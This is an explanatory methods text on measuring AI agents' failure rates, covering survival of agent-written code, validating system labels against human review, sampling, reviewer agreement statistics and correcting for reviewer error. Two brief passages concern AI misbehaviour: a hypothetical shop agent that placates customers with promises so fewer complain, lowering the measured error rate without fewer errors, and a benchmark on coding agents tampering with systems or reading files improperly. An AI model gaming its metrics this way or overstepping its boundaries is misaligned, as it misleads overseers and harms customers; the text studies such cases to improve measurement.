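In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much the result depends on how researchers measure it. They studied 854,139 lines of code that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories, and followed each line until the end of 2025, for at least five months. They compared human code with code from "human-supervised" agents (GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) and from a "fully autonomous" group that contains only Devin.

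The paper compares agent and human code using a hazard ratio, which compares how likely a change is at any given moment in two groups. In the paper's example, developers modify 1 in 1,000 of the still unchanged human lines on a given day. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for agent code then means that they modify 0.8 in 1,000 of its unchanged lines that day, and 1.5 means 1.5 in 1,000. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference. The method also accounts for lines that nobody has changed yet, a problem that also arises when correcting for label delay.

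Rahman and colleagues then calculated the ratio in 88 ways, 44 for each group of agents. They call each way of analysing the data a specification, so the word does not mean a set of labelling rules here. The table gives some of the results. Unless otherwise noted, Rahman and colleagues counted each line once, compared across all repositories, and excluded generated files and third-party code.

| Choice | Devin | Human-supervised agents |
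|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Generated and third-party files included | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Comparison only within the same repository | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | too few to test |
| Sample of lines, followed by identity | 1.29 | 0.67 |
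| The same sample, followed by line number | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Devin's code seems to last longer than human code in some rows and not as long in others. Much of this difference comes from one pull request, which added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines. Developers later changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. This pull request dominates the result when every line has equal weight, but has little effect when every pull request has equal weight. The eight-month requirement removes it and 141 others. Extra follow-up time has almost no effect. When Rahman and colleagues dropped the same 142 pull requests but followed the rest for only five months, the ratio was 1.72.

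*Will It Survive?*, an earlier study of the same code by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), uses invented numbers to show how much the result can depend on whether one counts lines or pull requests. One of 100 pull requests adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the others adds 10 lines that nobody touches. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines but the code from only 1% of the pull requests. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to know how often its agent's contributions need rework should use the second.

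Tracking errors come from the software that follows the lines. A program that looks for a line at its old line number reports a modification whenever somebody inserts text above that line or renames the file. Rahman and colleagues checked 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the modifications reported by this method were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line when it moves. Generated files cause a similar error, since rebuilding one changes all its lines. Nearly all the lines from generated files in the data came from human pull requests, and most were in one file. These lines made human code look far less durable than it was.

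### Why Devin's verdict changes and the other does not

For Devin, how the uncertainty is calculated matters even more than the hazard ratio itself. If a developer reformats a file and changes 1,000 of Devin's lines, that is one decision, but a statistical model that treats the lines as independent counts it as 1,000 pieces of evidence. Clustering the standard errors by repository accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Devin's first ratio in the table, 0.90, has a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if the lines are treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering.

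Across repositories, 15 of the 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code when the model treated lines as independent, but only 3 did when it accounted for clustering. Rahman and colleagues then shuffled the group labels among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. In 35% of the shuffles, at least 3 analyses still found that developers modified Devin's code sooner, so chance could easily have produced the original 3.

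Comparing code only within the same repository removes the differences between projects, but only 31 repositories contain both Devin's code and human code. None of these 22 analyses found a difference once the errors were clustered. That is very weak evidence of no difference, because with so few repositories the study could reliably detect one only if developers modified Devin's code at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate of human code.

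The result for the human-supervised agents is steadier, with 42 of the 44 hazard ratios below 1. With clustering, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 analyses, 19 showed no difference, and one showed the opposite. The last one tracked blocks of code by line number, the method that failed the manual check. Shuffling the labels rarely produced as many "longer" results (p = 0.008 both across and within repositories). Copilot accounts for most of the effect and was the only one of the four agents whose interval, 0.46 to 0.95 within repositories, excluded 1.

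Clustering also matters outside software. If one faulty product description causes 30 of the shop's 40 wrong refunds in a week, those 30 refunds are closer to one piece of evidence about the agent than to 30 separate pieces.

### Why somebody changed the code

Even a perfectly tracked edit is a poor label for failure, because developers also change code to add features or tidy it up. Long survival doesn't prove quality either, since unused code also goes unedited. To count failures, researchers must find out why each edit happened, but there are too many commits to read by hand.

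The traditional method is to search the commit messages for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues compared this with three language models on 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The keyword rules reached 0.38, and the language models reached 0.69 to 0.72, alone or combined. Two humans who labelled 100 of the commits agreed with each other at 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person.

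The keyword errors could produce false findings. When commits were classified by keyword, developers seemed to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but no language model confirmed this difference. One commit whose message began with "fix:" only restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic format check. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier study, a search for the security term "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of edits classified as preventive to 30% for agent code, compared with 19% for human code.

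After correcting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about one in four commits that modified earlier code repaired a defect, whether an agent or a human had written that code. If a company labelled every later edit as a failure of the original change, roughly three in four of those labels would be wrong.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about agents. They followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared agent and human code within repositories, with clustered errors. They found no clear difference in the hazard of any modification or deletion (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but agent code had a higher hazard of repair (hazard ratio 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human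 lines.

Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and also found no difference for modifications in general, with a ratio of 0.92. For repairs, the ratio was 0.68 when they classified by keywords first and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's classifier, which combines rules with a language model for unclear cases, agreed with one author's labels on 100 commits at a kappa of 0.94, so it may well be better than the keyword rules Rahman and colleagues tested. The higher repair rate is plausible and deserves more weight than a keyword count would, but its interval nearly reaches 1 and a second dataset has not confirmed it.

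Xia and Miller also found that the relative burden of maintaining agents' code was higher in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points merged without review. This is a correlation, but it fits the worry that a merge means little if nobody reviewed the change.

### Checking a system label against full reviews

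A company can check how good its system label is by having people review a random sample of cases in full. Suppose the shop wants to label a refund "wrong" if the customer contacts it again about the same order within 14 days, and "correct" otherwise. It needs to build this label from all its channels. A participant in evidueMaker's thread suggests exporting the resolved conversations and the contacts from email and telephone, putting the customers' addresses and numbers into one format, matching them by customer, and reading some of the matches to separate old problems from new ones. For refunds, the participant also recommends adding the payment records.

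The shop should write the rule down and leave it unchanged during the test. It should choose cases that are at least 35 days old. With newer cases, the reviewers would lack some of the evidence and miss the same late failures as the label, which would make the label look more accurate than it is.

Suppose four such weeks contain 4,000 cases, and the customer came back in 200 of them. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 25 of those 200, so the shop samples the two groups separately. The reviewers apply the full specification, and the software hides each case's group from them.

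| | Cases | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer came back | 200 | 100 | 42 | 84 |
| Customer did not come back | 3,800 | 400 | 8 | 76 |
| Total | 4,000 | 500 | 50 | 160 |

The reviewers found errors in 50 of the 500 cases (10%), but returning customers are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Scaling each group to its real size gives 160 errors in 4,000 cases, or 4.0%. The system label gives 200, or 5.0%, which is fairly close only because its missed errors and false flags partly offset each other. It correctly flags 84 of the 160 wrong refunds, a sensitivity of 53%, and wrongly flags 116 of the 3,840 correct ones, a specificity of 97%.

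The system label's sensitivity and specificity may change when the agent changes. Suppose a new version of the agent makes just as many errors but ends every conversation by promising that the money is on its way. Of the 40 customers with a wrong refund each week, only 10 now come back instead of 21, while the 29 false alarms remain. The error rate measured by the system label falls from 5.0% to 3.9%, although the true error rate is unchanged. Before the shop uses the label to compare versions, it has to check the sensitivity and specificity for each version separately. Rahman and colleagues did this for their classifiers and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups of code.

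Most of the uncertainty comes from the customers who did not complain. Finding 8 errors in 400 cases gives a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%, or 39 to 148 undetected errors among the 3,800. The sensitivity could then be from about 36% to 68%, even before we allow for uncertainty in the other group. Extra reviews should therefore go mainly to cases without an event. Reviewing only complaints would leave the shop with no estimate of these errors.

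If a language model assigns or checks the label, the shop can also run several models and have people review the cases on which they disagree. In Rahman and colleagues' test, all three models agreed on 84% of the hand-labelled commits, and their label matched the human one for 86% of those. When only two agreed, their label matched 54% of the time. The models shared many errors, however, so the random sample must include cases on which they all agreed.

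The shop should repeat the full check whenever it changes the agent, adds a support channel or receives a notice like Zendesk's in May. Between checks, it can review 50 randomly chosen silent cases a week. At an error rate of 2%, that sample will usually contain one error or none, so the shop needs to combine several weeks of reviews before it can estimate how many errors it is missing.

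## Assigning reviewers and measuring their disagreement

A full review takes ten minutes, so the shop can't give every case one. Suppose it has time to review 200 of each week's 1,000 cases. It has to decide which cases to review and who should review them, and both decisions affect the error rate it reports.

### Choosing the cases

Reviewing only suspicious cases can understate the error rate and hide an increase in errors. Suppose a program flags 100 of the 1,000 cases because the amount is unusual or the customer has complained, and 24 of the week's 40 wrong refunds are among them. If the shop reviews only the flagged cases, it finds 24 errors, which is 24% of the cases it reviewed and 2.4% of all cases. The true error rate is 4%. Later, the agent starts misapplying a new returns policy, the program doesn't flag these mistakes, and the errors among the 900 unflagged cases rise from 16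 to 48. The true rate is now 7.2%, but the reviewers still find 24 errors and the shop still reports 2.4%.

Reviewing flagged cases is a good way to find and correct mistakes, but to estimate a rate, the shop has to give every case some chance of selection. A simple random sample gives each case the same chance. A stratified sample, like the one that tested the shop's system label, draws at random from each group, here the flagged and unflagged cases. The table shows the results the shop could expect from each design, given the original 40 errors and reviewers who make no mistakes.

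| Cases reviewed | Errors found, on average | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 flagged cases | 24 | None for the whole week | – |
| 200 at random | 8 | 4.0% | ±2.4 points |
| 50 flagged and 150 unflagged, at random | 15 | 4.0% | ±1.9 points |

The stratified sample is the most precise because three quarters of its reviews go to unflagged cases, where most of the uncertainty lies. A simple random sample would need about 280 reviews to be as precise.

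When cases have unequal chances of selection, the shop has to weight each one by the inverse of its chance:

estimated error rate = Σ(yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the probability that case i was sampled, and yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer marks the case as an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reviewers find 12 errors among the 50 flagged cases and 3 among the 150 unflagged ones. Each flagged case had a 1 in 2 chance of being sampled, so it counts as two cases, and each unflagged case had a 1 in 6 chance, so it counts as six. The estimated error rate is (12 × 2 + 3 × 6) ÷ (50 × 2 + 150 × 6) = 42 ÷ 1,000, or 4.2%.

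The formula also works when every case has its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which the image-sharing site Pinterest has used daily for over a year. It estimates what share of users' views goes to content that breaks the rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. A small constant added to the score keeps the chance above zero for every item with views, and the score is never used as a label. Dobi and colleagues advise against relying on user reports because many harms go unreported and some users who seek out harmful content don't report it. Across policies, the measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

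Concentrating reviews too heavily on risky cases can make the estimate unreliable. If an unflagged case at the shop had only a 1 in 200 chance of being reviewed, a single error found there would count as 200 errors and raise the week's estimate by about 20 percentage points. The risk score may also be wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore combines the two approaches. It favours risky cases within each group, and the grouping protects against a badly calibrated score.

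A company with a model judge can also form groups by how well the judge predicts human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most human reviews when the judge is reliable in some groups and poor in others. The company first needs human labels from every group to learn where the judge is reliable.

### Assigning the reviewers

Suppose the shop's software assigns each of the week's 200 cases to a reviewer at random and gives 30 of them, also chosen at random, to a second reviewer. One reviewer, Ana, takes part every week. The software also mixes in ten old cases whose correct labels the shop already knows. The resulting 240 reviews take 40 hours.

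Reviewers don't see each other's labels until they have saved their own. Otherwise one might copy another's label, and the shop would learn nothing from their agreement. A shared draft causes a similar problem. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,794 runs by coding agents, and two people then reviewed the drafts independently. Their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels, but some of that agreement may come from the model because both people started from the same draft.

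The 30 shared cases show how often two reviewers give a case the same label. *CodeTracer* (2026) used this design for a random 15% of its coding-agent runs, and *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it for 30% of the runs by three agents that operate a desktop computer. The shop should include shared cases every week, since agreement may drop when a new reviewer starts or a new kind of request appears.

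Because Ana reviews cases every week, the weeks can be compared. If she reviewed all the cases in March and her colleague Ben reviewed all those in April, a higher error rate in April could come from the agent or from Ben's severity, a stable tendency to score the same work lower than Ana does. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, recommend that at least one reviewer work on every batch. They studied 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by a voice-and-video agent, in 14 batches. Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch, reviewer B scored about half of each batch from late May onward, and reviewer C worked on only one. A's scores allow comparisons across all the batches, and the nine batches that A and B both worked on show how much their scores differ on average.

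But A and B seem to have scored different recordings. In the largest batch, A scored 147 and B scored the other 188. We can't tell from such data whether two people would agree about a particular interview, and Zhang and Esposito also recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers. Even comparing averages works only if the difficulty of a case doesn't affect who gets it. If Ben received most of the complaints, he would look severe because more of his cases had gone wrong.

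The reviewers' standards can also change together over a year. Comparing the reviewers with each other would not reveal this, but having them label known cases at different times can. If they review the same kind of old cases in March and September and mark more of them as wrong in September, their standards have probably changed.

Known cases are also the only part of the plan that measures accuracy, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports. Hidden cases with known answers made up 25% of their items, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. The researchers made the unsupported claims by inserting errors into real sentences. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden cases correctly, according to *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Amazon's own account of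 the study. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 80%, so accuracy on known cases means little unless the proportions of supported and unsupported claims are also given. The shop should calculate accuracy separately for known failures and known successes.

The shop can take its known cases from old refunds whose outcomes bank and warehouse records have settled beyond doubt. With five known failures a week, it has 50 after ten weeks. If the reviewers catch 40 of them, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because cases with certain answers tend to be easy.

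### Kappa and rare failures

Once two people have reviewed the same cases, the shop can count how often they agree. The table gives an example with 1,000 runs, which would take the shop about eight months to collect at 30 shared cases a week.

| | Ben: wrong | Ben: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: wrong** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Ana: not wrong** | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

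Ana and Ben agree on 960 of the 1,000 runs, or 96%, but in 940 of those, neither reviewer saw a problem. Of the 40 runs that Ana labels as failures, Ben gives only 20 the same label, so their agreement on failures is 50%.

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, is:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.96. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer kept the same share of "wrong" labels but assigned them at random. Both would say "wrong" in 0.04 × 0.04 of the runs and "not wrong" in 0.96 × 0.96, so Pₑ is 0.9232. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. Even with 1,000 shared runs, its 95% interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.62, because the result depends mainly on the 60 runs that at least one reviewer labelled "wrong".

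Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 80% of the failures and wrongly labels 2% of the successes as failures, and their mistakes are independent. The next table gives the results for these reviewers on three kinds of failure.

| Share of runs that failed | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 78% |
| 4% | 95% | 0.48 | 51% |
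| 0.4% | 96% | 0.11 | 13% |

As failures become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, even if the reviewers are equally accurate. When only 4 runs in 1,000 fail, most "wrong" labels are false alarms, and two reviewers seldom raise the same one. A company should therefore compare kappas only between samples with similar shares of failures, and publish the four counts alongside them. If it added extra flagged cases to a sample, it should also weight the counts before calculating a kappa for its ordinary traffic.

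*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators on whether coding agents had overstepped their boundaries. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the system and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of these violations, since raw agreement was high. Rarity explains the low values, but it doesn't show that the judge can detect such violations. If a human labels two runs in 100 as violations and the judge picks two different ones, agreement is 96% and kappa is −0.02, yet the judge has missed every violation that the human found. Finding out whether the judge can detect them would require a sample with more true violations.

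Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers who have labelled the same cases. Krippendorff's alpha is needed when the number of reviewers varies from case to case or some labels are missing. It can also handle graded labels such as severity, counting a confusion of "under $20" with "over $500" as worse than one between neighbouring grades. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben's table, alpha is also 0.48. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used alpha because 52 experts had rated work tasks on graded scales, with at least two experts per task. Alpha was 0.54 for how far AI could automate a task and 0.51 for how much human involvement the task needed.

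### Published agreement on agents' runs

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. A second expert also labelled one agent's runs on one of the five sets of tasks. For 89.3% of these runs, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded. These runs are a small part of the data, and agreement could be different for the other agents and tasks.

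In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four of nine graduate students labelled each of 931 runs on mobile phones. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. Since 53% of the runs had succeeded, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, so 88.4% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement, but it is much harder to interpret. Agents attempted freelance projects such as animations and building designs, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but the best agent's work was accepted on only 2.5% of the projects. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of results would agree 95% of the time, so we can't infer from the 94.4% that the evaluators were careful, though they may well have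 been.

People agree less when they have to say what went wrong. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two panels of three annotators sorted the same 182 failed runs by type of failure and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs and matched the benchmark's final labels in 80% to 88% of runs for the harm, but in only 60% to 72% for the agent's failure mode. The shop should therefore expect more disputes over the cause of a wrong refund than over its consequences.

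### Why reviewers disagree

If each reviewer writes down a reason and a record number for every label, the shop can sort the disagreements by cause and work out what to change, which it can't do from the disagreement rate alone.

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ben overlooks a second payment in the log. | He changes his label as soon as he sees the entry. | A checklist and shorter sessions |
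| Vague rule | The policy requires the customer to return goods "promptly". | Both cite the same records, and similar cases keep causing disputes. | A number of days, and a new version of the label specification |
| Missing evidence | Only Ana's screen shows the warehouse record. | Their labels rest on different records. | The same file for everyone, and "cannot tell" if the record doesn't exist |
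| Difference of judgement | They disagree on whether scratched headphones count as "as new". | They still disagree after discussing the same records and a clear rule. | A decision by a senior reviewer, with both labels kept |

Vague rules probably account for many disputes. Zhang and Esposito compared their reviewers on each part of the scoring form. A and B gave similar scores for events such as a frozen video, but they differed by 1.4 standard deviations on the agent's response delays, because the form left them to judge how long a pause was too long. A limit in seconds would probably remove much of that gap. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), annotators classifying the failures of agent software began with a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundary cases were ambiguous and annotators interpreted the categories inconsistently. In a later check by an independent human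 annotator, kappa was 0.65 to 0.71 for failures from GitHub. These numbers don't show how much of the increase came from clearer rules.

Reviewers who see the same evidence can still disagree. Two annotators for *AlphaDiana* (2026) decided which of 17 error codes applied to each failed run in a set from reasoning agents. They disagreed on 15% of the 347 decisions that had passed a check for common evidence. *OSReward* (2026) discards runs with unresolved quality problems instead of forcing a label on them. That suits a benchmark, whose makers can choose their test cases, but a team running agents in production would distort its error rate if it discarded its hardest cases. It should label them "cannot tell" and keep them in the count.

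### Settling the label

Ana and Ben disagree on 40 of their 1,000 runs, and the rule for settling these disputes can triple the error rate.

| Rule | Runs counted as wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers must say "wrong" | 20 | 2.0% |
| One "wrong" is enough | 60 | 6.0% |
| Each disputed run counts as half | 40 | 4.0% |
| A senior reviewer decides and finds 14 of the 40 wrong | 34 | 3.4% |

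**Majority vote** needs a third reviewer only for the 40 disputed runs, because two matching labels already form a majority. That takes about 7 hours. Voting works well when reviewers are usually right and make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers independently catches 80% of failures, the majority catches 90%. But if a failure is so well hidden that each reviewer has only a 40% chance of catching it, the majority has a 35% chance, which is worse than a single reviewer. For such failures, sending every run that any reviewer labels as wrong to a senior reviewer works better. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* goes further and accepts every failure type that either panel found, which also lets in both panels' false alarms.

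*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) offers some evidence for voting. Four experts labelled runs in which several agents worked together. One of the four questions required finding invented values in long transcripts, and the experts' agreement on it was only 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. Yet a model judge agreed with their majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. We would expect this if voting cancels out individual differences in strictness, although the judge and the majority could also share a bias.

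In **adjudication**, a senior reviewer examines the records and both reviewers' reasons, then decides. She should not see their names and, like the first reviewers, she should judge the action before she learns its result. Lù and colleagues had their annotators discuss disputed runs until they reached a clear label. Discussion is useful while the rules are new, but the more confident person may win regardless of the evidence.

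The senior reviewer should also check some of the runs on which everyone agreed, because reviewers can agree on a wrong label. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs from *AgentRewardBench* that appeared to be clear successes and on which the original reviewers had agreed. The expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share of failures among such runs could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, and the expert could be wrong too.

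Mazeika and colleagues audited every project that the evaluators had passed, then re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects for wrongly rejected work. They found none, which puts the rate of such mistakes below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That limit is still more than twice the best agent's pass rate of 2.5%. If 5.8% of that agent's rejected projects had been acceptable, its true pass rate would be about 8%.

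**Keeping the split** means storing "one of two reviewers said wrong" as the label. A single final label would make a disputed case look as certain as a unanimous one. Disputes can also reveal errors in the reference labels. In *DeepFact*, a model challenged existing labels with written evidence, and experts compared its argument with the original reasoning. Amazon reports that accuracy on the hidden cases rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four such rounds. Some of that gain may come from reviewing the claims four times, since Amazon mentions no comparison group that reviewed them again without the model's challenges.

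The argument against counting a disputed run as half wrong is that many disputes come from a reviewer's mistake rather than a difference of opinion. If Ben overlooked a payment, the half-wrong label gives his mistake the same weight as Ana's correct reading. The split also depends on who is on the team, so hiring a stricter reviewer would change it even if the agent stayed the same. The shop also has to decide whether to recover a refund, and a half-wrong label doesn't settle that.

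The case for adjudication is stronger for labels of results, since a customer either was or wasn't entitled to the $80. Whether the agent acted soundly is sometimes a matter of discretion under the policy, and when it is, the shop should publish the share of labels on which reviewers disagreed next to the adjudicated rate. For both kinds of label, it should record who assigned each original label so that it can estimate how severe each reviewer is.

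## Correcting rates for reviewer error and changes of reviewer

Reviewers who miss some failures and raise some false alarms distort the reported failure rate in a predictable way. If the shop knows how often they make each mistake, it can calculate the true rate from the reported one. Even without those error rates, it can tell whether the reported rate changed because of the agent or because of a change of reviewer, as long as the reviewers have labelled some of the same cases.

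### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let p be the true failure rate, Se the reviewers' sensitivity and Sp their specificity. The "wrong" labels consist of the failures that the reviewers catch and the successes that they flag by mistake:

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 80% of wrong refunds and pass 95% of the other cases. If 40 of 1,000 cases are wrong refunds, the reviewers catch 32. They also flag 5% of the 960 correct cases, which is 48. The shop therefore reports 80 errors, or 8%, although the true rate is 4%.

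| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 4% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

These reviewers overstate low failure rates, because false alarms outnumber missed failures, and understate high ones. Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which its two authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for model judges:

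p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags failures no more often than successes. The smaller J is, the more dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. When J is 0, the labels contain no information about the failure rate.

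### How uncertain the correction is

The shop estimates sensitivity and specificity from the known cases in the reviewers' queues. Suppose that over 20 weeks those cases included 100 failures and 100 successes, and the reviewers labelled 80 of the failures and 5 of the successes as wrong. In the last five weeks they also reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen new cases and labelled 80 as wrong.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. In the notation used here, with q for the observed rate, it is:

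variance ≈ [q(1 − q) ÷ M + p²·Se(1 − Se) ÷ n₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ n₀] ÷ J²

M is the number of new cases, n₁ the number of known failures and n₀ the number of known successes. The shop's 95% margin is about ±6 percentage points, so the true rate could be from zero to about 10%.

About 85% of that variance comes from the specificity, which affects nearly every case when failures are rare. Having ten times as many known successes would halve the margin to about ±3 points, while the same increase in known failures would hardly change it. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the best split for these reviewers is 13 known successes for every known failure. The shop's weekly five known successes and five known failures are reasonable for measuring sensitivity but poorly suited to this correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the split adaptively,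 which helps because the best split depends on error rates that are unknown at the start.

The margin also doesn't account for any difference between the known cases and the new ones. If the true specificity on new cases is 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate should be 1.4%, not 4%. A ten-point error in sensitivity matters less, since a true sensitivity of 70% instead of 80% would give 4.6%.

The problem is worse for rarer failures. If 0.4% of refunds go to a stranger, the same reviewers would flag 53 of 1,000 cases on average. If the share of refunds going to a stranger doubled, they would flag 56. The count varies by about 14 in either direction through chance alone, so the shop wouldn't notice the doubling. Chance can also push the observed rate below the false-alarm rate, which makes the estimate negative, such as −1.3% when 40 of 1,000 cases are flagged. The shop can report this as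 zero, but should give the interval with it.

Rechecking the flagged cases often improves the estimate more than a better correction does. If a senior reviewer rechecks the 80 flagged cases and removes all 48 false alarms without dismissing a real failure, 32 failures remain, a rate of 3.2%. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 80% gives 4.0% again, but the margin falls to about ±1.4 points. The recheck takes roughly 13 hours.

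*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, applies this correction. A model classified 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or not. On labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 97%). The researchers calculated the intervals with a bootstrap: they randomly redrew the papers and both error rates 10,000 times and repeated the whole calculation each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty in all three. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human comments, so the researchers had to assume that the model makes mistakes on such pairs at the same rate.

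### How overlapping reviewers reveal severity

To follow a trend, the shop needs at least one reviewer in common between consecutive periods, but it doesn't need to know anyone's error rates. For example, Ana could review alone in March, she and Ben could each review a random half of the cases in April, and Ben could review alone in May.

| Month | Ana's "wrong" labels | Ben's "wrong" labels | Raw average | On Ana's scale |
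|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8% | – | 8% | 8% |
| April | 7% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| May | – | 10% | 10% | 6% |

The raw error rate rises by 2 points. But in April, when Ana and Ben each labelled a random half of the cases, the share Ben labelled as wrong was 4 points higher than Ana's. Subtracting those 4 points from his May figure of 10% gives 6%, so by Ana's standard the agent's error rate has fallen by 2 points.

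The adjusted figures still contain Ana's own mistakes. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, her rates of 8%, 7% and 6% correspond to true rates of 4.0%, 2.7% and 1.3%.

Subtracting a constant is an approximation for yes-or-no labels. If one reviewer catches a larger share of failures than another, the gap between their rates depends on how many failures there are. Subtraction works in this example because Ana and Ben catch the same share of failures and differ only in their false alarms.

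### The interviewing agent that seemed not to improve

Zhang and Esposito found a case in which a change of reviewers hid almost all of an agent's improvement. The recruitment firm micro1 uses the agent, Zara, and the study covers 2,611 interviews recorded between March and August 2026. Reviewers filled in a form with nine groups of items, such as response delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. The study's stability index is the standardised average share of items passed. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or audio that went permanently out of sync with the video.

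On the same batches, reviewer B gave index scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did. Across all recordings, B flagged critical failures in 2.0% and A in 5.0%. Part of that difference arises because B joined after critical failures had peaked, but on the same batches B's rate was still 2.2 percentage points lower. B was therefore stricter on graded items but more lenient on critical failures, so a single strictness score for each reviewer would have corrected one measure and distorted the other.

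The batch a recording belonged to explained 1.4% of the variation in individual index scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Zhang and Esposito estimated one effect for each batch and one for each reviewer, with reviewer A as the reference, so each batch effect is the score A would be expected to give in that batch. They then smoothed the batch effects over time, giving less weight to those estimated less precisely.

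| Monthly trend | Raw | Adjusted for reviewers | A's scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index, in standard deviations | +0.002 | +0.102 | +0.124 |
| Critical failures, in percentage points | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

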